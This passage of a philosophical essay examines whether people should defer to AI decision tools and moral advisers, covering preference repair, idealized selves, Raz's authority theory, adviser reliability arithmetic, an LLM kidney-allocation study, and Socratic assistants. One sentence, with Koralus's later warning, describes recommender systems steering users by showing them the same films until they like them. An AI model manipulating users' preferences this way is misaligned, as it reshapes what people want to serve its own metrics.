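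Infante and colleagues read Savage's change of mind in the same way. When he reduced Allais's problem to the eleven tickets that mattered, he in effect added a third choice to the two that conflicted and trusted it more than either. They see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it led him to the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

The dispute has practical consequences when the person can't be consulted. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They propose to estimate how far those answers departed from expected utility theory (by overweighting small probabilities, for example), remove the departures, and choose according to the preferences that remain. Infante and colleagues object that the patient may not have made the mistake this procedure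 corrects. Someone who gives the usual answers to Allais's problem has just read that a chance is 1%, and doesn't believe it is really 5%.

Infante and colleagues don't reject the calculation itself. A doctor has to decide somehow, and she may need to adjust the patient's answers to fit a model she can use. They call this regularisation, and they object only when someone presents the result as what the patient truly wanted. They also accept that some choices are mistakes. A customer who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has misread the tariffs, and a tool that points this out imposes no values on him worth worrying about.

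Critics think Infante and colleagues attacked too simple a target. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise, although they had directed part of their argument at him. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons her way to them. On this account, purification doesn't require a perfect reasoner hidden inside each person. That may make the concept defensible, but it does little to help Mr. S. choose among the three repairs, because his attitudes would fit together after any of them.

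### What an ideal self would want

Philosophers have a more ambitious version of the same hope. Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value, perhaps after learning all the facts and thinking them through. This view explains how someone can be wrong about her own values. It also seems to give decision tools a target, since a sufficiently capable tool might predict what the ideal self would value.

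Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view but doubts that it gives a single answer. If people were like a robot with its goal written in a separate part of its program, one could add knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal. But human values are a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, so idealizing them has to create a coherent goal, and different ways of idealizing them may create different goals.

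Suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. It is unclear whether her ideal self has read it, because she would call the effect brainwashing beforehand but say afterwards that the book had opened her eyes. "Full information" seems to require that she read it, but then the order of her reading may also matter, since someone who read the novel late might respond differently from someone who read it first.

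Letting a person choose the process of idealization herself may not settle the matter, because people are often as torn about how to reflect as about what to do. Similarly, a group that disagrees about which voting rule is best can't resolve the disagreement by using the best one. Letting her ideal self choose the process is circular, because someone must already have decided which self is ideal.

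Carlsmith still thinks some choices would be mistakes. He can be confident that devoting his resources to eating bricks would be one, because none of his plausible ideal selves would do it. When his ideal selves disagree, he suggests treating them as advisers and accepting that the actual person has to choose. A company that offered to predict what its customers would want "on reflection" would have to decide how much they learn, in what order, and how heavily consistency counts against their other values. Those decisions would determine the prediction for some customers.

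### Hard choices

Sometimes a person has no conflict to repair and still can't rank her options. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates this with a choice between working as a musician and as an accountant. Accountancy offers more security and music more artistic pleasure. If neither job seems better overall and the two are exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should make accountancy the better choice. For many people it wouldn't, so the jobs were not equal.

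This can cause errors in a program that checks for consistency. Suppose it offers three answers, "musician", "accountant" and "no preference", and records the last as a tie. A user has no preference between the two jobs. If the accounting job is then offered with higher pay, she prefers it to the original accounting job but still has no preference between it and music. The program reports a contradiction, because if music ties with the original accounting job, it must be worse than the better-paid one. On Chang's view she has not contradicted herself, and the conflict arises because the designer gave her no way to say that the jobs were on a par.

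Parity is only one explanation of such cases, and philosophers dispute it. Some think that one option is better but the person doesn't know which, others that "better" is vague here, and others that the values can't be compared at all. A tool that assigns a single number to each option can't represent parity, so its designer takes a side in that dispute, knowingly or not.

Chang thinks that a person facing options on a par can commit to one and so create a new reason for choosing it, for example by deciding to be someone who puts art before security. The person can also drift, which means picking an option without committing to any feature of it. Kozlovski concludes that handing hard choices to an AI system would mean giving up the power to shape one's own life. The software could name a job, but there was no right answer for it to find.

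### What AI can add, on ideal assumptions

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks what AI can contribute to easy, hard and transformative choices. He assumes that the people using AI are already rational, that the AI is unbiased and draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, and that users can judge roughly how accurate those conclusions are.

In an easy choice, a person could in principle rank the options by their expected value without help. AI can find options and facts faster, estimate probabilities better, and ask questions that help her see what she values. A good weather forecast, for example, helps her decide whether to take an umbrella. Villiger warns that even in easy choices, a film service can improve its predictions not only by learning a viewer's taste, but also by showing him the same kind of film until he comes to like it.

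For hard choices, Villiger adopts Chang's account and gives AI a more limited role. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might talk it over with a chatbot and realise that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others. She might also adopt a reason from the chatbot's text as her own. Villiger considers the objection that the AI would then be the author of her decision. He agrees that it would be wrong simply to commit to whatever the chatbot recommends, but holds that a reason becomes hers when she recognises it as a reason and endorses it.

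That seems right, but a suggestion also sways people most easily when their options are on a par. If she could have endorsed a reason for either career, which reason she endorses may depend on which one the chatbot mentioned first.

AI systems that learn from behaviour may not detect that a choice is hard, because people can behave the same way for different reasons. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep playing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. Someone who drifts may play tennis today and football tomorrow, just like someone who is indifferent. Villiger suggests programming AI to flag possible cases of parity, for example when the options serve different kinds of value and neither value dominates. Without such a flag, the software may present a preference as an existing fact about the user when it was hers to decide.

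Choices that the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative pose a different problem. Paul argues that some experiences, with becoming a parent as the standard example, are so new that a person can't know what they will be like for her until she has them. The experience may also change what she values, so that a woman who loved parties comes to prefer evenings at home. Before she decides, she can't assign parenthood a value in the expected-utility calculation, and she doesn't know whether to base that value on her current preferences or on those she would have as a parent.

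Villiger gives several reasons why even ideal AI could not complete the calculation by collecting data from people who already have children. People's utility scales have no common zero or unit, so one parent's 80 can't be compared with another person's numbers unless two points on their scales can be matched, and nobody knows how to match them. Ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and how much they like an outcome is only part of its value.

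More personal data would not solve the problem. Some bioethicists have proposed a program that would read a patient's emails and social media posts to predict which treatment she would choose. Applied to parenthood, it might count how many baby videos she watches. To make a prediction from that count, it would need a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more. A rule drawn only from her own past would not rely on other people, but she has never been a parent. So the prediction would rest either on other people's values about parenthood or on her own values about other things.

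Villiger then argues that even if the predictions were accurate, the person choosing would still have to decide how much her present preferences should count against her future ones. She can't settle that with data, because it is a question about values. He concludes that if the values of the options don't determine the rational choice without AI, adding AI doesn't change that.

Villiger's assumptions make the benefits he finds in easy choices a best case, since real AI systems have biases and real users misjudge them. The limits he finds in transformative choices are more robust because he reaches them even after assuming a nearly ideal AI. But those limits concern finding the rational choice, and a prospective parent may still value an accurate forecast that can't determine which choice is rational. Because Villiger assumes rational users, his paper also doesn't cover people like Mr. S.,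 who come to the tool with conflicting preferences.

### Showing every repair

Defenders of the instrument view have a good reply to much of this. The tool can show Mr. S. all three repairs, with the job each puts first and what each implies about the value of rank, and let him choose. If he finds that a full professorship is worth little more to him than an associate one, he has learned something about himself without being told what to want.

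This works well for three jobs. But ten jobs can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, and no one will read a list of all the coherent rankings. The designer has to shorten the list, perhaps by showing only the rankings that change the fewest answers, keep the answers the user felt surest about, or follow from a simple rule. These methods can produce different lists. The list may also omit other options, such as describing the outcomes in more detail so that the conflict disappears, or leaving the preferences as they are.

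Even a complete list leaves the designer some influence. Suppose a tool shows people both repairs of Allais's problem, the cautious one and the adventurous one. It could display only the eleven tickets that matter, as Savage did. People would then compare $500,000 for certain with ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million, and many would probably take the certain money. Or it could display all hundred tickets, with no prize on the other 89. People would then compare an 11% chance of $500,000 with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, and many would probably choose the bigger prize. By Savage's axioms these are the same decision. Both versions of the tool list every repair and leave the choice to the user, yet they would tend to lead people to opposite choices.

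The critics are therefore right that showing every repair doesn't make a tool neutral, because someone still chooses the questions, their order and how the repairs appear. But a friend who gives advice makes similar choices, and so does a cafeteria manager, who has to put something at the front of the counter, so a person who avoids decision tools doesn't escape such influences. Mr. S. might do better with a program that shows him three repairs than with a colleague who tells him to take the money.

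The designer's choices also matter less in some cases than in others. Suppose Mr. S. had a fourth offer, D, that he preferred to each of the other three. His preferences among A, B and C would still form a circle, but D would come first however he repaired it, so he could take that job without repairing anything. A tool can check for an option like D before it asks anyone to change an answer. With only the three original offers, each repair leads to a different job, so the designer's questions could influence which one he takes.

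## The case for following an adviser that judges better

Even if a program influenced which job Mr. S. took, some philosophers would see little wrong with his following it, provided it judged such matters better than he did. They care mainly about whether he does what he has most reason to do, and they think that someone who knows of a better judge than himself has a good reason to listen.

### Authority as a service

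Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how a person could ever be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that legitimate authorities help people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- Normal justification: she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.
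- Independence: on this matter, it is better for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself.
- Dependence: the authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to her.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well does better by following the board's rules than by inventing her own, because the board is better placed to judge how to manage a marina. If she doesn't care about slides, she loses little by leaving the decision to the board. Raz adds that the rule replaces her own reasons for and against slides. She shouldn't weigh the fun of a slide against the rule, because the board was supposed to consider that fun when it made the rule.

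Raz's theory is about authorities that can impose duties, which a decision tool can't do. But he compares following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device. In each case a person uses her own judgment to decide what to rely on, as a sailor does when she trusts satellite navigation over her sense of direction.

The independence condition keeps the theory from giving the best judge authority over every decision. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. A woman may have good reason to pick her own husband even if a matchmaking program would pick a better one. Placani points out that the condition can be hard to apply, because a person may be unable to compare the value of choosing well with the value of choosing for herself. Mr. S. could face that problem with his career.

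### Lowering the risk of wronging someone

Insisting on deciding for oneself is harder to justify when other people will suffer from a mistake. Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If someone else is more likely to judge correctly whether an act is wrong, following her judgment lowers that risk, so deference is sometimes morally required and even admirable. Suppose a nurse is unsure whether to tell a patient's family something he asked her to keep secret, and she knows a colleague who judges such cases better. If she insists on working it out alone, the patient and his family bear the extra risk.

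Some critics of deference accept much of the case for following an adviser that judges better. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Howell holds that it may be better to reach a moral truth without deferring, but allows that the risk of acting wrongly might almost always outweigh that advantage.

Others deny that moral experts exist. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, replies that some adults have learned more about morality than others, even if all are equally capable of learning about it. Everyone accepts that children should defer to their parents on moral questions, and the gap in experience doesn't disappear as soon as a child becomes an adult.

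Sreenivasan's main example is a man with a tiny apartment whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview. The man could offer the cousin his floor, pay for a hotel, or find a friend with a spare couch, and he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she tells him the friend's couch is fine. Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with taking her word for it, even if the man never understands why she is right.

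Many people still find it odd to defer to someone else's moral judgment. Enoch suggests that moral judgments usually come with emotions, and that these respond to whatever makes an act wrong, such as an animal's pain, rather than to the fact that it is wrong. Someone who gives up meat on an expert's word may do the right thing without feeling anything for the animals. Critics also worry that people who defer lack moral understanding, which is one reason some designers want advisers to ask questions instead of giving answers.

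*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the simpler explanation that moral deference looks suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone no more reliable than oneself. If that is right, whether moral deference is suspect depends largely on how reliable the adviser is.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the nurse is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions of this kind and her colleague is right about 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the colleague is no more likely to be wrong when the nurse is. Over 1,000 questions, the results would look like this:

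| | Colleague right | Colleague wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 595 | 105 |
| Nurse wrong | 255 | 45 |

They disagree on 360 questions, and the colleague is right on 255 of them, or about 71%. If the nurse follows her colleague whenever they disagree, she gets 850 questions right instead of 700. If she keeps to her own view whenever they disagree, she still gets 700, as if she had no adviser. This is a good argument for Raz's claim that a directive should replace a person's own reasons. If the colleague were also right only 70% of the time, each of them would be right in half their disagreements, and the nurse would gain nothing by deferring.

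The 71% figure depends on the nurse's and the colleague's errors being independent, but the nurse does better by deferring even if they aren't. The colleague is right on 150 more questions than the nurse, so the colleague must be right in most of their disagreements. Depending on how their errors overlap, the colleague could be right in anywhere from 67% to 100% of them.

Even if her colleague judges better on average, the nurse may be the better judge of patients she has known for years, in which case she should defer only about the others. The seriousness of mistakes matters too. Following her colleague halves the number of errors, from 300 to 150, but it would be worse for patients overall if the colleague's errors were terrible and the nurse's were trivial.

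The bigger problem is that measuring the 85% requires comparing the adviser's answers with the correct ones. A hospital can do this for software that looks for tumours in scans by waiting for the biopsies, but nobody has a list of correct answers to the nurse's questions about secrets. If her colleague's true figure were 60%, the colleague would be right in only 39% of their disagreements, and always following the colleague would reduce the nurse's correct answers from 700 to 600.

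Raz's own theory runs into this problem, because he writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that an authority meets his conditions. Placani doubts that they always can, partly because what the right reasons require may be too vague for anyone to say whether following the authority helps. Kirby argues that this requirement is inconsistent with Raz's defence elsewhere of the authority of governments over citizens who would never accept, even after inquiry, the values on which those governments act. Whichever position Raz takes on governments, an adviser's reliability is little use to a nurse who can't detect it.

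### Advisers that start from the user's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a program that would reduce the need for an answer key. The user supplies the principles, and the program works out which option fits them best. For example, someone who cares about the environment may throw a paper cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the rubbish goes. The program would find out and tell her. Its advice amounts to "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

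Users who can't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the program would infer rules from the answers. Moral experts could add filters so that the program wouldn't advise anyone to steal or kill. They could also write ready-made versions, such as a Catholic one for people who want to follow the Church's teaching but aren't sure what it requires. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that all this would increase people's autonomy, because people often fall short of their own standards through ignorance, haste or bias.

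Much of this adviser's work can be checked against the facts, since anyone can follow the cup to the recycling plant. The proposal is weaker when the user's principles conflict. Suppose she cares about both animals and workers and has to choose between a restaurant that buys humanely raised meat but underpays its waiters and one that does the reverse. The program's advice has to depend on how much each concern matters to her, and she may have no settled view until somebody asks.

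Giubilini and Savulescu expect some advice to be unwelcome. A user who asks the program to make her altruistic in a strictly impartial way may learn that she should give away half her income. She might give a third instead, or decide that she doesn't believe in impartial altruism. They count this as a strength, because it pushes her towards reflective equilibrium. But they admit that she has no independent way to check the program, because she judges its answers by the same principles she gave it.

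Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) go further in *Artificial moral experts*, arguing that some AI systems could count as moral experts. They define a moral expert as someone who knows what people ought to do, or who can at least help them see what they have good moral reasons to do. They answer the objection that ethicists disagree by arguing that different moral theories often reach the same conclusion, and that people facing conflicting experts can consult several, as they do with doctors. They also reject the objection that deference undermines autonomy, because choosing to trust an expert can itself be an autonomous decision, especially when there is no time to study the reasons.

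Their argument supports deference to human experts more than to software, because the system they favour asks questions and gives no verdicts. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects that they assume machines can have moral expertise, a possibility philosophers have not yet examined.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Perhaps an adviser wouldn't need a track record if it could prove its conclusions. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and if the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the premises. Consider two proofs about the hospital with one free bed:

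| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about value | The bed should go to the patient who will gain the most years of life | The bed should go to the patient who has waited longest |
| Premise about fact | The younger patient will gain the most years | The older patient has waited longest |
| Conclusion | The younger patient should get the bed | The older patient should get the bed |

Both proofs are valid, so both would pass the check, which would leave open who gets the hospital's one bed. Medical records can settle the factual premises, but neither they nor the check can settle which premise about value to accept. Checking does rule out faulty steps, and it requires the adviser to state every premise, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion can see which premises to dispute.

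Tests of less formal moral reasoning often have the same limit. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) asked people to score from 1 to 4 how convincingly an AI system had derived a specific rule from a moral value. The raters could mark a value as irrelevant to the case, but the scale didn't measure whether it was a good value to hold.

Ordinary prose arguments are also harder to check than formal proofs. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict, and that a model's written reasoning can leave out the bias that produced its answer. Some researchers have proposed having two AI systems debate each other to reveal the truth, but to confirm that debate favours the truth, they need questions whose answers they already know.

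### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers can test an adviser's consistency without an answer key. If it answers a yes-or-no question one way and a reworded version the other way, one answer must be wrong, provided the question has a right answer. An adviser that does this with 20% of questions gets at least 10% of its answers wrong. The test gives only a minimum error rate, because consistent answers can all be wrong.

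Other researchers compare a program's advice with experts' advice. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a single medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly four duties, such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, applied to the possible responses and said which response was right. The program then predicted what she would advise in new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer for each case.

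Later projects drew on more people. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for scoring AI systems' moral reasoning. Meier reports that the recommendations of a program that advises on clinical ethics differ little from those of human ethicists. Such agreement shows that a program could stand in for the experts when they are busy. But agreeing with a panel on 90% of yes-or-no questions shows only that the program's reliability is within ten percentage points of the panel's, and nobody has measured the panel's reliability.

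Favourable ratings are even less like a check against known correct answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate the quality of moral evaluations by people and by the language model GPT-4, without telling them which was which. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) cites that study and *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) among several in which people often judged a language model's moral advice more balanced or empathetic than human advice.

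The word "perceived" in Dillion and colleagues' title matters because high ratings show that people like the advice and may be willing to take it, but a well-written argument for the wrong conclusion could also earn them. People are more likely to follow advice that impresses them, so high ratings, if anything, make an independent measure of reliability more urgent.

A more promising approach is to look for faults that nearly everyone recognises. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes using AI to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgments. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests models on five skills instead of only comparing their verdicts. These skills include noticing the morally relevant features of a case and recognising that information is missing. An adviser that allocates the hospital bed without asking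 how ill the patients are has made a mistake, whatever one thinks about age and waiting time. Tests like these can show that an adviser makes fewer such mistakes than its user, which is a good reason to listen to it, but they can't show that it gives age and waiting time the right weights.

### Who gets the kidney

In their own study, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, Dickerson and colleagues examined the weights. They gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices that earlier researchers had given to people. In each choice, two patients need a kidney, only one kidney is available, and the patients differ in ways such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

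When the patients differed in only one respect, the models generally agreed with most people that the kidney should go to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. Differences were larger when considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people had compared eight patient profiles in pairs. They tended to put age before drinking, but might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

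Dickerson and colleagues also used cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide people. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In the divisive cases, most models often chose the patient whom most people rejected. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity.

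The models' answers also showed much less variety and doubt. Across the first set of choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers over repeated runs. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" made little difference.

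Training on human answers helped only partly. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When the coin flip was available, the trained models did use it, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

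None of this shows that the models chose the wrong patients. The participants in the earlier studies were members of the public, mostly from Western countries, and their majority view doesn't establish which choices were right. Choosing a coin flip isn't always a sign of wisdom, since people may do it to avoid responsibility, as Hosseini suggests in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026). And a doctor who gives the same answer every time may have a firm principle.

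The results are still a problem for anyone who wants a hospital to defer to such a model. Four of the 28 pairs of profiles compare a young heavy drinker with an old light drinker. DeepSeek's rule and Llama's rule pick opposite patients in all four, so the hospital's choice of model would decide who got the kidney, and neither model would be likely to signal any doubt. Newer models may behave differently, but a hospital can test them by comparing their answers, even if it doesn't know which answers are right. If two advisers disagree on more than 30% of yes-or-no questions, they can't both be right 85% of the time, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

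### Human advisers have no answer key either

Defenders of deference can reply that nobody has measured Gina's reliability either. Sreenivasan stipulates that the man knows she is a good judge of generosity. People take moral advice from friends, priests and grandmothers with no independent way to check it, and it would be absurd to tell them to stop. If taking that advice is reasonable, the defenders may say, it is unfair to demand more from a program.

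People have some evidence about how well their advisers judge. Rodríguez-López and Rueda describe someone who tends to react hastily in ways he later considers wrong, while his friend's immediate reactions match what he thinks a couple of days later. His later, calmer opinions give him a rough standard, and by that standard his friend is the better judge. A user could test a program the same way by writing down her first reaction and the program's advice and comparing both with what she thinks a week later.

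This test works best when the main problem is temper or haste. It works less well if the advice changes what she thinks a week later, because a persuasive adviser would then pass whether or not it was right. She could reduce this problem by not reading the advice until the week is over, but that doesn't help with an urgent decision. The test also measures the adviser against her own calm judgment, so when several people must make a decision together and their calm judgments conflict, an adviser can pass one person's test and fail another's.

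So the reply succeeds against anyone who trusts human advisers without measurement but rejects software only because nobody has measured it. It doesn't supply the missing 85% or show that the evidence for the two kinds of adviser is equally good. The man has seen Gina be generous when she had to give something up, and a program has no comparable history. A program can answer thousands of test cases, far more than Gina would agree to, but those tests are most informative where people already agree on the answers.

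The number of people who rely on an adviser also matters. If Gina weighs generosity wrongly, a few of her friends will treat their cousins a little worse than they should. But if every transplant centre uses a program that gives too much weight to drinking, the same kind of patient will lose out in all of them, and doctors who have learned to defer to the program will be less likely to notice the mistake.

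## The case for advisers that question people instead of giving verdicts

Many philosophers would see something wrong with simply taking an adviser's word on moral questions, even if the adviser never made a mistake and everybody knew it. Sliwa, who defends trusting moral advice, discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Suppose Eleanor asks such an adviser instead of thinking about these issues herself, and it tells her that eating meat is wrong. She believes it and becomes a vegetarian, but when friends ask why, she can say only that the adviser told her so.

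Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, limits the doubt to "pure" moral testimony, meaning moral claims given without any reasons. Trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer is uncontroversial, and so is listening to moral advice and assessing it critically.

### What is missing when someone defers

Hills thinks that people like Eleanor lack moral understanding. As *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes Hills's account, a person with this understanding can explain why an act is right or wrong, follow someone else's explanation, and reach moral conclusions of her own. Eleanor doesn't know why eating meat is wrong, so she can't tell whether the reason also applies to eggs or leather shoes. She could ask the adviser each time, but she would then depend on the adviser's judgment, while a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", in a phrase of Hills's that *Becoming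 One's Own Moral Compass* quotes.

This argument works even if the adviser is infallible, because it concerns what Eleanor can do rather than whether her belief is true. But it doesn't show that she was wrong to listen. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, and that understanding matters in ways mere knowledge does not. It adds that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal, which is not the same as bad. Eleanor can accept the verdict and look for the reasons later. The adviser might even help her find them, since *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative and not merely deferential.

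People rely on experts about engines and tax without embarrassment, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath finds it "off-putting" when they do the same about right and wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* presents this as a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If they do, an expert on them should be as welcome as any other. The paper argues that people are suspicious only because they see moral advisers as no more reliable than themselves. If so, Eleanor's deference should stop seeming odd once everyone knows that her adviser is always right. If it still seems odd, the explanation is incomplete. Either way, the fact that people find her deference odd doesn't show that she has done anything wrong.

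According to *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024), Howell objects that someone who defers can do what a virtuous person would do without becoming virtuous, because virtues take practice, as playing a musical instrument does. There is also something insincere about a vegetarian who sees nothing wrong with what happens to animals. An infallible adviser would make Eleanor's conduct faultless without improving her character. That seems right about her first week. Over a longer time, though, giving up meat might make it easier for her to care about animals, since she would no longer have a reason to avoid thinking about them.

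In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) argues that the explanations based on understanding and virtue both fail. According to Landes and colleagues, her alternative is that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, and that those who always defer free-ride on everyone else's. Part of her case is that a community needs members who can notice when its priests, parents or philosophers are mistaken. A community with an infallible adviser would not need this check, but no real adviser is infallible.

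All these objections are about Eleanor, not the animals she eats. If eating meat is wrong, the animals benefit equally from her stopping whether or not she understands why. If she insists on working it out for herself and eats meat for another year in the meantime, more animals are harmed while she learns. This supports Enoch's argument that people should minimise their risk of doing wrong. The objections give Eleanor good reason to want more than a verdict, but no good reason to ignore one from an adviser she knows to be reliable.

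### The same dilemma, with a verdict and with questions

Suppose Eleanor is still undecided when her grandmother roasts a leg of lamb for a birthday dinner. She asks an adviser whether she may eat it. "No," it replies. "Killing animals for food is wrong, and avoiding an awkward moment doesn't justify it." Eleanor skips the lamb and eats the potatoes.

A different adviser first asks Eleanor what she is inclined to do. She says she will eat the lamb, because refusing would hurt her grandmother. The adviser asks, "Would you eat it if a stranger had cooked it?" She says she probably wouldn't, after what she has read about farms. "Is your worry about how the animals live, or about killing them?" Eleanor hadn't separated the two, and she decides it is mainly how they live. "Do you know how this lamb lived?" She does, because it came from a neighbour whose sheep graze on the hill behind the house.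 She eats the lamb and resolves to stop buying meat from the supermarket.

The second conversation took longer, and if the first adviser was right, it led Eleanor to do the wrong thing. But she now has a reason that she can explain to her friends and apply to eggs.

### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, designed an adviser that questions people because they objected to the alternatives. They reject outright any system that makes people's moral decisions for them. They also criticise programs such as Giubilini and Savulescu's, which work out what the user's own principles imply, because once the user has chosen her values, she only has to accept or refuse the advice and needn't see how it follows from them. If the program broke down, she might decide no better than before she had it.

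With the Socratic assistant, the user proposes the first answer to a dilemma and has the final word. In between, the program questions her about it. Lara and Deckers give it six functions, shown here with questions it might ask Eleanor:

| What the assistant does | A question for Eleanor |
|---|---|
| Checks her factual claims | "You say fish feel no pain. What is that based on?" |
| Looks for unclear concepts | "By 'humane', do you mean painless or free to roam?" |
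| Tests the logic of her argument | "You won't eat dogs because they are intelligent. Are pigs less intelligent?" |
| Compares her view with ethical theories and common opinion | "Most people think eating eggs is fine. Why do you disagree?" |
| Warns her about conditions that impair judgment | "You slept for four hours. Can this wait until tomorrow?" |
| Advises on carrying out her decision | "Could you tell your grandmother before she goes shopping?" |

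The program would draw on databases about science, language and logic, on experts in ethics and argumentation, and on sensors that monitor the user's body and surroundings.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, explains how an assistant called SocrAI is meant to be neutral. Its designers would give it only procedural values, which are standards for reasoning well whatever the conclusion, and no substantive ones such as equality or the greatest happiness. Lara expects this to make the program easier to build, because standards such as clear concepts and valid arguments seldom conflict, whereas moral principles often do. SocrAI would have no face or body and would not imitate emotions, since users who grew attached to it might become dependent or easy to manipulate.

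Lara also wants the assistant to use virtual reality so that people can experience a situation from someone else's position. He thinks this can be neutral too if it produces only "cognitive" empathy, which means knowing how another person thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help.

In reply to the worry that a neutral assistant would train people to argue well for anything, Lara argues that many widely accepted moral positions would fail if people had to make them consistent, precise and factually sound. He accepts that several incompatible positions would pass, and welcomes this because people can choose their values more freely when they see a range of defensible ones.

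The philosopher Jon Rueda told Nautilus in January 2023 (*Can AI Help Us Be Better People?*) that nobody had developed the assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it. In 2021 Lara thought human teachers were much more agile in conversation than software, but that advantage has shrunk considerably since.

### Telling someone and getting them to look

Landes and colleagues support the Socratic design by distinguishing authority from inspiration. If a friend tells you that it is raining, you rely on her word, but if she points at the window, you see the rain for yourself. If she turns out to be a habitual liar, you have reason to doubt what she told you but not what you saw.

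An adviser can inspire someone to rethink their reasoning even by accident. In one example, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. He knew nothing about the mistake, and she found it without needing to trust him.

The best argument for advisers that ask questions may be that a good question can help even when the adviser has poor moral judgment, because the user checks the answer herself. Deferring to a moral adviser, by contrast, makes sense only if the adviser is reliable, and nobody has a list of correct answers to measure that against.

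A question helps only if the user thinks it is worth answering. The biologist would normally laugh off her colleague's joke, but she would check her tests if a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right ones. Landes and colleagues therefore want users to take the program seriously enough to think about its questions, but not to treat it as an authority. That balance is hard to design for, and phrasing the advice as a question isn't enough. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a verdict phrased as a question. A statement that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure can still make a user examine her reasons, if she treats it as a claim to test.

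### Judgments that survive further questions

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that people will need AI's help because modern life presents more decisions than they can handle well. But if the software steers them by how it frames their options, their lives will increasingly follow priorities that aren't their own. Tailoring the framing to each person makes this worse, because people who see different prompts have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus therefore wants AI agents that work like a good philosophy tutor.

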